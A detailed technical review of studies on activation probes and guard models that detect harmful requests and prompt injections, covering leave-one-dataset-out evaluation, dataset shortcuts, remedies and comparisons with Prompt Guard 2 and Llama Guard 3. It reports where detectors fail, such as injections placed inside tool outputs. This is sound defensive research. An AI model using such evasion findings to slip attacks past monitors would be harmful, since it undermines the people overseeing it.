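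$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation instead shuffles all the prompts together, trains on four fifths and tests on the remaining fifth. About 320 of the 400 HarmBench prompts are therefore in the training data, and the rest are in the test data.

An audit by Fomin found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all between the purely benign collections. LODO training data therefore includes some of the harmless test prompts, although Zenity Labs says in *Looking Inside*, its blog post about the study, that it never includes any of the test set. The low false-alarm rates on some of these collections may be slightly too low as a result. No malicious prompt appeared in two datasets.

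### The drop on four language models

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.079 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.153 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.169 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of malicious-benign pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order rises from 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000 under LODO. Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.910 under LODO, almost the same as the 8B model, so using a larger model from the same family didn't help. For the smallest Qwen model, Fomin gives the difference as 16.5 points, which doesn't match the two AUROCs in the same row.

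Six of the datasets come with an official test set, and the Llama probe scored 0.997 on these after training on the same sources. The official test sets did not reveal that the results were inflated, although developers often rely on separate test sets to catch this.

### What the pooled AUROC compares

The 11 single-class datasets have no AUROC of their own, so Fomin pools the scores from all 17 classifiers and computes a single AUROC. This means comparing, for example, the score of a malicious prompt from the password-extraction dataset Mosscap with that of a benign prompt from Dolly, although different classifiers produced them. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) point out in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* that this kind of pooling assumes that scores from separately trained classifiers are comparable.

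An invented example shows what happens if they aren't:

| Held-out dataset | Malicious prompts | Benign prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 |
| A and B pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

Each classifier ranks its own dataset perfectly, but the malicious prompts in A score below the benign prompts in B, so 4 of the 16 pooled pairs are in the wrong order.

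Holding out a dataset can cause such a mismatch by changing the malicious share of the training data, and this usually lowers the result. Holding out Mosscap, which is entirely malicious, cuts that share from 47% to 41%, while holding out Dolly, which is entirely benign, raises it to 52%. A classifier trained on a smaller share of malicious prompts tends to give lower scores, so the Mosscap prompts would score too low and the Dolly prompts too high. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) showed in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that this effect can be large when the test set is a single example. On random data, where a fair AUROC is 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

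Fomin's logistic regression gives the two classes equal total weight, which should remove most of that effect. But the 17 classifiers still differ because each was trained with a different dataset left out, so the pooled drop of 8.4 points may partly reflect mismatched score scales as well as worse ranking. Mismatched scales can't affect the AUROC for the six datasets that contain both classes, since one classifier scores all the prompts in each. AUROC on those six ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, which shows that ranking is poor on some unfamiliar datasets. A cleaner design would hold out a malicious and a benign dataset together and score both with the same classifier.

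Thresholds transferred badly too. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets, so the default of 0.5 was far off for several. Gemma had the highest LODO AUROC of the four models, but its accuracy at the default threshold was only 68.3% with ordinary activations, against 81.8% for Llama. The Gate AI evaluation, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes, tests threshold transfer by fixing one threshold at a low false-positive rate and using LODO to check whether it carries over to the held-out datasets.

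### Harmful requests and prompt injections

A harm detector has to assess what is being requested, whereas a prompt-injection detector has to detect that an instruction comes from someone with no authority to give it, though the instruction itself may be harmless. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) explains that some of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code, are merely instructions to reverse the assistant's text or answer in Base64. In Mosscap, the malicious prompts are attempts to obtain a password, and they count as attacks only because the system prompt instructs the model to keep the password secret.

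The table gives accuracy under LODO on Llama-3.1-8B at the default threshold. For the purely malicious datasets this is recall, and for the purely benign ones it is the share of prompts the probe let through.

| Dataset | Content | Prompts | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 520 | 100% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 100% | 42.8% |
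| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool results | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% |
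| Qualifire | Mixed | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Mixed | 546 | 37% | 77.7% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% |
| Enron | Company emails | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Dolly | Instructions | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% |

AdvBench and HarmBench are the only datasets of direct harmful requests. Together they have 920 prompts, and removing both would barely change the pooled AUROC. The most relevant results for harm detectors are therefore the two recalls, 90.8% and 42.8%.

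Holding out whole categories of attack helps explain the higher result. When Fomin removed both AdvBench and HarmBench from the training data, combined recall on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two collections resemble each other in activation space, so when only one is held out, the other still supplies similar training prompts. This fits the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which probes trained on neither collection missed more than half of AdvBench.

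HarmBench's low score also depends on the read position. At the same layer, a probe on the last token of the chat template caught 65.0% of HarmBench and 97.7% of AdvBench, but its recall on the email injections in LLMail fell from 71.4% to 29.1%. Fomin kept the user's last token for the main results because it did better across the whole pool, most of which is not harmful requests. Someone building a harm detector from the same numbers would probably have chosen the template token. A lower threshold might also have helped on HarmBench, since David and Fomin's similar probe usually ranked HarmBench prompts above harmless ones.

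More training data doesn't always help. Holding out BIPIA and InjecAgent, the other two injection datasets, along with LLMail raised recall on LLMail by 9.9 points. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of trade-off in *Beyond AUROC* when they varied the reference prompts their jailbreak detectors used. Better coverage of one family of attacks could reduce coverage of others.

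InjecAgent has the strangest results. Recall was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B, and on Llama-3.3-70B it was 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another. The probes may be responding to the format of the prompts, which include definitions of tools the model can call and the results of those calls. A probe that responds to this format could score 100% or 0% on InjecAgent without recognising a single injection. None of the purely benign sources consists of such tool conversations, so testing on this pool can't show whether a probe flags everything in this format.

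Liu ran that missing check on 15 detectors that read text rather than activations. They flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of harmless tool outputs, and how well they caught attacks also depended heavily on the benchmark. PIGuard, which was trained on more than a thousand complete BIPIA inputs, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, both at a 1% false-positive rate. It had also seen most of InjecAgent's attacks in training, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed those attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught them no more often than attacks it had never seen. So text-based detectors have the benchmark problem too, and having the same form as the training examples seems to matter more than containing the same attack text.

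The datasets also differ in what their labels mean. According to *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, a review by the security company HiddenLayer, "benign" in the Jayavibhav dataset means only that a prompt contains no injection. A probe that learned from AdvBench to flag harmful requests would therefore be marked wrong for flagging a harmful request without an injection. Accuracy on Jayavibhav fell from 94.5% on its official test set to 69.1% under LODO. This was the largest drop among the six datasets with an official test set, and the smallest was 1.2 points, on SafeGuard. Different labelling rules may account for some of the drop on Jayavibhav.

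### Identifying the dataset from the activations

Fomin trained a classifier to predict from a prompt's activations which of the 18 datasets the prompt came from. Using last-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

The figure was higher, at 96.6%, on features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers use it because a single feature is often easier to interpret than a single coordinate of the activation. The encoder computes

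$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The one in this study turns the 4,096 numbers of a layer-27 activation into 131,072 features, and on average 47 of them are active on a token. The original layer-27 activations gave 86.4%, so spreading the same information over many more features made the dataset easier to identify.

A probe could therefore use the dataset as a shortcut, but that doesn't show that it does. For more direct evidence, Fomin took the 16 directions that best identify the dataset and measured how much of the malicious-benign probe's weight vector $w$ lies among them. If $P$ is the projection onto those 16 directions, the share is

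$$\frac{\lVert Pw\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

The projection of $w$ onto the 16 directions came to 9.2%, against 0.4% for random sets of 16 directions. The random value matches theory, because 16 of 4,096 dimensions should hold about 0.39% of a random vector's squared length. Fomin calls the 9.2% a share of the norm, but it is comparable with the random baseline only as a share of the squared norm. That makes the projection about 30% as long as $w$.

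Random directions are a weak baseline for this pool. AdvBench is entirely malicious and Dolly entirely benign, so a direction that truly measured malice would also help tell them apart, and the dataset classifier would use it. The probe would therefore overlap somewhat with the dataset classifier even if it relied on no shortcut. The overlap would be more informative if the dataset classifier were trained only on malicious prompts, because malice could not then help identify the dataset.

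### Which features depend on one dataset

Fomin also tried to find individual shortcuts among the sparse-autoencoder features. The method compares each feature's weight in a probe trained on all the data, $w_j$, with its weight when dataset $i$ is missing, $w_j^{(-i)}$, and keeps the lowest ratio:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

This is the feature's coefficient retention. Three made-up features in a pool of three datasets show how it behaves:

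| Feature | All data | Without Enron | Without Mosscap | Without Jayavibhav | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.30 |

The first keeps most of its weight whichever dataset is held out. The second gets nearly all its weight from Mosscap. The third changes sign when Jayavibhav is held out, so it counts as evidence of an attack in one probe and of a harmless prompt in another.

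Fomin classes a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B are shortcuts (28%), as are 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with 0.7. It also rises as more features are included, reaching 43% for the top 200 at the 0.5 cut-off.

Low retention shows that these features each depend on one dataset, but not that they are shortcuts. Six of the 14 Llama features lose their weight when Mosscap is held out, and Mosscap supplies the pool's password-extraction attacks. A feature that correctly recognises attempts to extract a password would therefore lose its weight too. Some of the six may instead respond to incidental parts of Mosscap's format, such as the system prompt that all its examples share, but retention alone can't be used to distinguish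 the two kinds of feature.

The best test is to remove the suspected features and measure how well the probe generalises. Removing them barely changed the average LODO AUROC over the datasets with both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Individual datasets changed more, with Deepset gaining 2.8 points and Jayavibhav losing 2.4. In the abstract listed by the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Fomin gave the 28% figure as part of the reason classifiers fail to generalise. The latest version of the paper states that other features compensate for the missing ones, and that it doesn't claim the shortcuts cause the gap. This is the right reading of the result, and it leaves open the possibility that many weaker features together carry the same accidental information, in which case removing 14 of them would have little effect.

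### Seven remedies

Training on data from several sources and testing on data from a new one is known as domain generalisation, and researchers have developed methods for it. Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | What it does | Change under LODO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Learns features that hide the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
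| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by inverse size | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by inverse square root of size | Does the same in a milder form | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack category | Balances kinds of attack instead of datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
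| Zeroing shortcuts (Gemma) | Sets the 22 suspected features to zero | +0.7 |

These changes seem to be in accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable to the 8.4-point gap in AUROC, but all are far too small to close it. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more than the average. Subspace projection raised it by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing ten random sets of 16 directions changed the average by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset clearly affect the probe, but removing them mostly moved the errors from one dataset to another.

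Eleven of the 18 datasets contain only one class, which limits what domain-adversarial training can achieve. The training aims for features with the same distribution in every dataset. If it fully succeeded, the features would have the same distribution in AdvBench, which is all malicious, as in Dolly, which is all benign, and no classifier could use them to separate the two better than chance. Removing information about the source therefore also removes much of the information about the label. In practice the training doesn't fully succeed, and Fomin found no setting that both improved average accuracy and gave stable results when repeated.

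Weighting has a different limitation, because it changes how much each prompt counts but adds no prompts whose label differs from the usual one for their form. If every tool conversation in the training data is malicious, no set of positive weights will let the probe learn what a harmless one looks like. None of the seven remedies added matched pairs like the twins that Wu and Wei built, so their failures are little evidence about whether better training data would close the gap. Fomin also describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive.

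### Distances to the class averages

One comparison in the study concerns the readout. Latent Prototype Moderation is a method that classifies a prompt by its distance to the average malicious and the average benign activation. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of class $c$ and $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix, describes how activations spread around it. A difference of 2 counts for a lot along a direction in which activations rarely vary, and for little along one in which they vary widely. The method needs no optimiser, but because it uses the spread it isn't a class-mean readout of the kind that Sim and Park test with whole benchmarks held out. With one $\Sigma$ for both classes, it gives heavy weight to any accidental feature with a small spread, just as a fitted boundary can.

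When each dataset was held out in turn, logistic regression classified 81.8% of prompts correctly and the Mahalanobis readout 76.0%. Fomin takes this to mean that finding hidden instructions requires a learned boundary. That is plausible for injections, since logistic regression led by 31 points on BIPIA and 37 on LLMail. But those two datasets hold almost a quarter of the prompts and account for its whole overall lead. Based on the per-dataset figures, the Mahalanobis readout was ahead by about 3 points on the other 15 combined. It also raised fewer false alarms on all five benign sources. On the Enron emails, for example, its false alarm rate was 7.3%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression.

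The two readouts tied on direct harmful requests, where each detected about 643 of the 920 prompts. The Mahalanobis readout was better on AdvBench (94.4% against 90.8%) and worse on HarmBench (38.2% against 42.8%). These are accuracies at one threshold, so they don't show which readout ranks prompts better.

### Comparison with guard models

Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with three alternatives that work from the text: Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier for injections and jailbreaks; Llama Guard 3, a Meta model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content; and Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to judge whether the input was safe.

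The paper's main comparison favours the probe. At the default threshold it caught 66.7% of the injections in emails, code and tables, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. But the probe flagged 6.8% of benign prompts and Prompt Guard 2 only 0.4%. An appendix sets the probe's threshold so that its false-positive rate equals that of each competitor, which gives a fairer picture:

| Detector | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections | Extraction |
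|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

With equal false alarms, Prompt Guard 2 beats the probe on injections, jailbreaks and extraction, so the claim that the probe substantially outperforms existing guardrails doesn't hold for Prompt Guard 2. The probe beats Llama Guard 3 on attacks other than harmful requests, but it misses 36.1% of harmful requests, while Llama Guard 3 misses 2.6%. These figures suggest that Llama Guard 3 is the better choice for detecting harm in direct requests, though it requires running a second large model.

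The judge's poor result on injections depends heavily on its instructions. In a separate test on a sample of injections and benign prompts, its recall ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the instructions, but the version that reached 93% also flagged 18.9% of the benign prompts. With three worked examples in its instructions, the judge caught 46.0% of injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at the same false-positive rate.

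None of these comparisons is fully like for like, because LODO keeps the test dataset out of the probe's training, while the released guard models may have trained on it. PIGuard's success on the benchmark it had trained on shows how much that can matter. Zenity also sells security for AI agents and gains if buyers come to distrust the free alternatives. Still, the study's main finding counts against the company's own probe, and Fomin released the code so that others can check it. Zenity Labs concede that the probe's false-positive rate is "still quite high" and recommend it only as one part of a larger system.

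That rate may well be higher in use, because the benign datasets in the pool are mostly instructions and old company emails. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of a linear probe on Llama-2 to flag 5% of harmless Dolly prompts. The same threshold flagged 19.8% of harmless messages from real users in ToxicChat.

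## Class means against fitted boundaries on seven benchmarks

Fomin compared Mahalanobis distances to the class averages with logistic regression, but only at one threshold. That left open how plain class means would do and which readout ranks unfamiliar prompts better. Sim and Park measured the ranking directly with Geometry-Lite, a detector that applies class-mean, nearest-neighbour and logistic-regression readouts to the same activations. Fitted boundaries do clearly better on benchmarks that also supplied training prompts. When a whole benchmark is missing from training, class means catch up on average, and Sim and Park conclude that they are the more stable choice on the hardest held-out benchmarks. Their figures show that performance drops less with class means on held-out benchmarks, but much of the difference comes from how well each readout does on its own training prompts, and which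 readout does better varies between new benchmarks.

### From layer margins to 39 summaries

Sim and Park read every layer, unlike most probes, which read only one. They always read at the last token of the chat template. At each layer, each of the three readouts turns the activation into a number that Sim and Park call the margin. A positive margin puts the prompt on the harmless side and a negative one puts it on the harmful side. A 32-layer model gives three lists of 32 margins per prompt.

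Thirteen summaries then replace each list of margins. As an invented example, suppose a harmful request passes through a six-layer model, and one readout gives the margins 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5, −0.9 and −0.7. The prompt starts on the harmless side and crosses to the harmful side at layer 4. The "late" layers are the last third, here layers 5 and 6.

| Group | Summary | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Final margin | −0.7 |
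| Position | Lowest margin | −0.9 |
| Position | Sum of the amounts below zero | 2.1 |
| Position | Share of layers below zero | 0.5 |
| Position | Average change per layer, from first to last | −0.22 |
| Position | Lowest late margin | −0.9 |
| Position | Share of late layers below zero | 1 |
| Change | Total movement towards the harmful side | 1.5 |
| Change | The same, between late layers only | 0 |
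| Shape | First layer below zero | 4 |
| Shape | Standard deviation of the changes | 0.35 |
| Shape | Total movement in either direction | 1.9 |
| Shape | Net movement divided by total movement | 0.58 |

A second prompt whose six margins are each 1 higher would never leave the harmless side. Its two change summaries would still be the same as the first prompt's, because they depend only on the differences between layers. A detector that used only those summaries could not tell the two prompts apart.

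The three readouts produce 39 summaries, which a logistic regression combines into one harm score. The regression has 39 weights and an offset, regardless of the language model's size. The full detector is less lightweight than its name suggests, because the nearest-neighbour readout must store every training activation at every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B and about 2,000 training prompts, that is about 260 million numbers.

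Sim and Park also built two simpler detectors that skip the summaries and pass one score per layer to a logistic regression. The class-mean stack (MultiLayer-DIM) scores each layer by projecting the activation onto the line between the two class means. The fitted-boundary stack (MultiLayer-Linear) scores each layer with that layer's own logistic regression. Both combine the layers in the same way, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the readout. Even the class-mean stack involves some fitting, since it learns one weight per layer.

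### Scores on familiar benchmarks

The experiments cover nine models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks are XSTest, WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench, DoNotAnswer, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat. The first test uses 70% of the prompts from all seven for training and 30% for testing. Paired prompts, such as the safe and unsafe versions in XSTest, stay on the same side of the split so that no test prompt has its twin in the training set. Sim and Park repeat this with three random splits. Their prediction counts imply about 870 test prompts per split, or roughly 2,900 prompts in all.

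| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Class-mean stack | 0.911 | 57.4% |
| Best single layer, fitted boundary | 0.941 | 68.6% |
| Fitted-boundary stack | 0.954 | 74.7% |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 75.0% |

The class-mean stack did worse than the best single layer in all nine models, even though it uses every layer. At a 5% false-positive rate, it missed 17 more of every 100 harmful prompts than the fitted-boundary stack did. Geometry-Lite's summaries did not really improve on the raw scores, so they are mainly useful for finding out which parts of the signal matter.

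*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which tests probes for various concepts, reports cases where logistic regression recovered a concept well but the difference between class means did not. A covariance-weighted linear method beat the mean difference by 0.117 AUROC on the paper's 22 hard test cases, but by only 0.002 on the 54 easy ones. All of these tests used data similar to the training data, which favors fitted methods.

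### One benchmark held out at a time

Leave-one-benchmark-out testing (LOBO) follows the same steps as Fomin's LODO, but with seven benchmarks instead of 17 datasets. Fomin's pooled AUROC compares scores from different classifiers, which Sim and Park avoid by computing AUROC separately for each held-out benchmark. Their benchmarks also share one task, whereas Fomin's pool mixes harmful requests with prompt injections. The table gives averages over the nine models.

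| Held-out benchmark | Best single layer | Class-mean stack | Fitted-boundary stack | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.832 | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.862 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
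| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| Mean | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.898 |

On a new benchmark, the gap of 0.043 between the two stacks disappears. Reading many layers also helps more than it did on familiar benchmarks. The best single layer's score falls from 0.941 to 0.842, and the layer that scored best in training can be a poor choice for the new benchmark. On Qwen3-1.7B, that layer reached only 0.600 on WildJailbreak, while the fitted-boundary stack reached 0.905.

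The two stacks have equal means because large differences on individual benchmarks cancel out. The class-mean stack is ahead by 0.078 on ToxicChat and 0.066 on JailbreakBench, and it leads on both in all nine models. The fitted-boundary stack is ahead by 0.065 on DoNotAnswer, also in all nine models, and by 0.045 on WildJailbreak, where it leads in eight. A different set of seven benchmarks, with more like ToxicChat or more like DoNotAnswer, could easily have given one stack a higher mean.

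*Latent Undertow* (2026) found the same kind of reversal when it held out each of 29 datasets in turn on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Larger probes did better on average, but the plain linear probe had the highest recall on InjecAgent. So average performance on held-out datasets only weakly predicts which probe will do best on a new one.

The DoNotAnswer row is also hard to interpret because that collection contains only harmful prompts, and Sim and Park don't explain where they got the harmless ones. If the harmless prompts came from a different source, part of a detector's 0.974 could come from telling the sources apart. This row favors the fitted-boundary stack more than any other row does, so the uncertainty also affects the comparison.

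### The three hard benchmarks

Before comparing any methods, Sim and Park set aside BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as a hard subset because these contain real user messages, human labels and preference data. They then ran Geometry-Lite with one readout at a time, using that readout's 13 summaries. These single-readout versions differ slightly from the two stacks, which use raw scores.

| Readout | All seven, familiar | Hard three, familiar | Hard three, held out | TPR at 5% FPR, hard three held out |
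|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.883 | 0.836 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.858 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Fitted boundary | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The two middle columns of AUROCs give the best evidence for Sim and Park's conclusion. Class means score the same on the hard benchmarks whether or not those benchmarks contributed to training, while holding them out lowers the AUROC by 0.056 for the fitted boundary and 0.069 for nearest neighbours. The comparison is imperfect because the familiar figure pools the three benchmarks into one AUROC, while the held-out figure averages three separate ones. But the pattern makes sense, at least for nearest neighbours, because holding out a benchmark removes the similar prompts they depend on.

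Combining readouts lowered the score here. Class means with nearest neighbours scored 0.773, below either alone. The final logistic regression is fitted on the training benchmarks, where nearest neighbours do very well, so its weights can't account for their failure on the next benchmark. It is also fitted on the same prompts as the readouts it combines, and those readouts score better on these prompts than they will on new ones.

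All of these detectors are far from practical use on unfamiliar prompts, as the last column shows. The best one catches three in eight harmful prompts while flagging 5% of harmless ones, and setting the threshold to flag exactly 5% requires labelled prompts from the new benchmark. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested harm scores on prompts it had transformed without changing their meaning. It found that F1 at a threshold fixed in advance, which reflects both missed prompts and false alarms, fell more than AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank prompts. A detector that keeps its training threshold could therefore do worse than this table suggests.

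Sim and Park don't break down the 0.837 and 0.825 by benchmark, but the two stacks show a similar gap on the same three benchmarks, with 0.839 for class means and 0.822 for fitted boundaries. The LOBO table gives the stacks' scores on each benchmark, and ToxicChat accounts for all of their gap. The stacks are nearly level on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the fitted-boundary stack leads on BeaverTails in eight of the nine models. Without ToxicChat, the class-mean stack averages 0.82 and the fitted-boundary stack averages 0.83.

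However, the hard subset leaves out JailbreakBench, even though the fitted-boundary stack did worse on it than on PKU-SafeRLHF. Class means did much better than the stack on JailbreakBench, so replacing PKU-SafeRLHF with it would widen the class-mean lead on the hard subset from 0.017 to 0.037. The choice of hard benchmarks therefore didn't bias the result in favour of class means, but it does considerably affect the size of the gap.

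The results from the nine models are also not independent, because all nine score the same prompts. The three hard benchmarks average about 450 prompts. With that many prompts, split evenly between the classes, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is larger than the 0.012 gap between 0.837 and 0.825. Using the same prompts for both readouts cancels some of that error, and averaging over three benchmarks reduces it, so the gap may well be real. The ToxicChat difference is probably too large to be sampling error.

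### Position and layer-to-layer change

Sim and Park also kept all three readouts and varied the summaries. This tests whether the detector needs a prompt's position relative to the boundary or its movement from one layer to the next.

| Summaries used | All seven, familiar | All seven, held out | Hard three, held out | TPR at 5% FPR, hard three held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only (12) | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.690 | 16.7% |
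| Change only (6) | 0.900 | 0.795 | 0.781 | 27.2% |
| Position only (21) | 0.954 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 29.8% |
| Position and change (27) | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.823 | 30.4% |
| All 39 | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

Position alone does about as well as position, change and shape combined. Adding change to position raises recall on the hard held-out benchmarks from 29.8% to 30.4%. On familiar benchmarks, Sim and Park found that adding the change and shape summaries corrected 108 errors and introduced 62 across 23,481 predictions.

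They also offer a measurement that is less convincing than the AUROCs, which compare position and movement more fairly. On the hard held-out benchmarks, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in a single step between layers averaged only 11.7% of the separation in position. But position builds up over many steps, so one step would be small by comparison even if movement carried the whole signal.

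The two kinds of information also partly overlap. The position group includes the average change from the first layer to the last, and the layer-trajectory detector that Sim and Park tested (0.945 on familiar benchmarks) can recover much of a prompt's position by adding up the steps it receives. Still, someone building a detector of this kind can drop the change and shape summaries with almost no loss in performance.

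### Why a fitted boundary can lose more

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain the difference between the two kinds of direction. They call the difference between class means a pattern, because it follows how activations move when a concept changes. A linear probe is a filter, which reads the concept from wherever it can do so most accurately. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, the two directions are

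$$w_{\text{pattern}} \propto \Delta, \qquad w_{\text{filter}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

If the features are independent, the filter weights each one by its gap divided by its squared spread, as the best linear boundary described earlier does. The two directions are the same only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

The earlier illustration, with one harm feature and one accidental feature, can also show how much each direction loses when the benchmark changes. The numbers are again invented. Harm has a gap of 2 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Style, say a slight difference in politeness between two sources, has a gap of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1. For any direction $w$, the separation is the gap along it divided by the spread along it:

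$$\text{separation}(w)=\frac{w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2\sigma_1^2+w_2^2\sigma_2^2}}$$

The mean-difference direction has weights 2 and 0.5, so its separation in training is $4.25/2.00=2.12$. The covariance-weighted direction has weights 2 and 50 and a separation of $29/5.39=5.39$. If the new benchmark has no style gap and everything else stays the same, both directions keep a gap of 4. The first direction's separation is then 2.00, while the second's drops to $4/5.39=0.74$ because its large style weight still adds noise.

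| Direction | Separation in training | AUROC | Separation without the style gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 2.12 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference after rescaling | 4.49 | 0.999 | 1.65 | 0.88 |
| Covariance-weighted | 5.39 | 0.9999 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

In the middle row of the illustration, rescaling alone, with no optimiser, produces a large part of both the training advantage and the later loss. Sim and Park's logistic regression first rescales every coordinate to unit spread, while their class-mean readouts use the activations as they are. Their comparison therefore combines the effects of fitting and rescaling. Computing class means on rescaled activations would have shown how much each contributes.

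As before, swapping the roles of the two features reverses the outcome. If the quiet feature is harm and the noisy feature is the coincidental one that disappears, the mean-difference direction falls from 2.12 to 0.12, while the covariance-weighted direction falls only from 5.39 to 4.64. ToxicChat may resemble the first case and DoNotAnswer the second.

Fel and colleagues recommend the mean difference for changing what a model relies on, but their argument favours the filter for detecting a concept in familiar data.

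### What the separation ratio measures

To test directly whether class means keep their signal, Sim and Park calculate a separation for every readout at each late layer:

$$S=\frac{\lvert \bar m_{\text{harmless}}-\bar m_{\text{harmful}}\rvert}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{harmless}}+\sigma^2_{\text{harmful}}}}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average margin of a class and $\sigma^2$ its variance. When the classes have equal variance, this measure equals the separation from the illustration divided by $\sqrt2$. They average it over the last third of the layers, once for the six training benchmarks and once for the held-out one, then divide the held-out average by the training average.

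| Held-out benchmarks | Readout | Training | Held out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Projection on the mean difference | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| All seven | Distance to class means | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| All seven | Fitted boundary | 2.70 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Hard three | Projection on the mean difference | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
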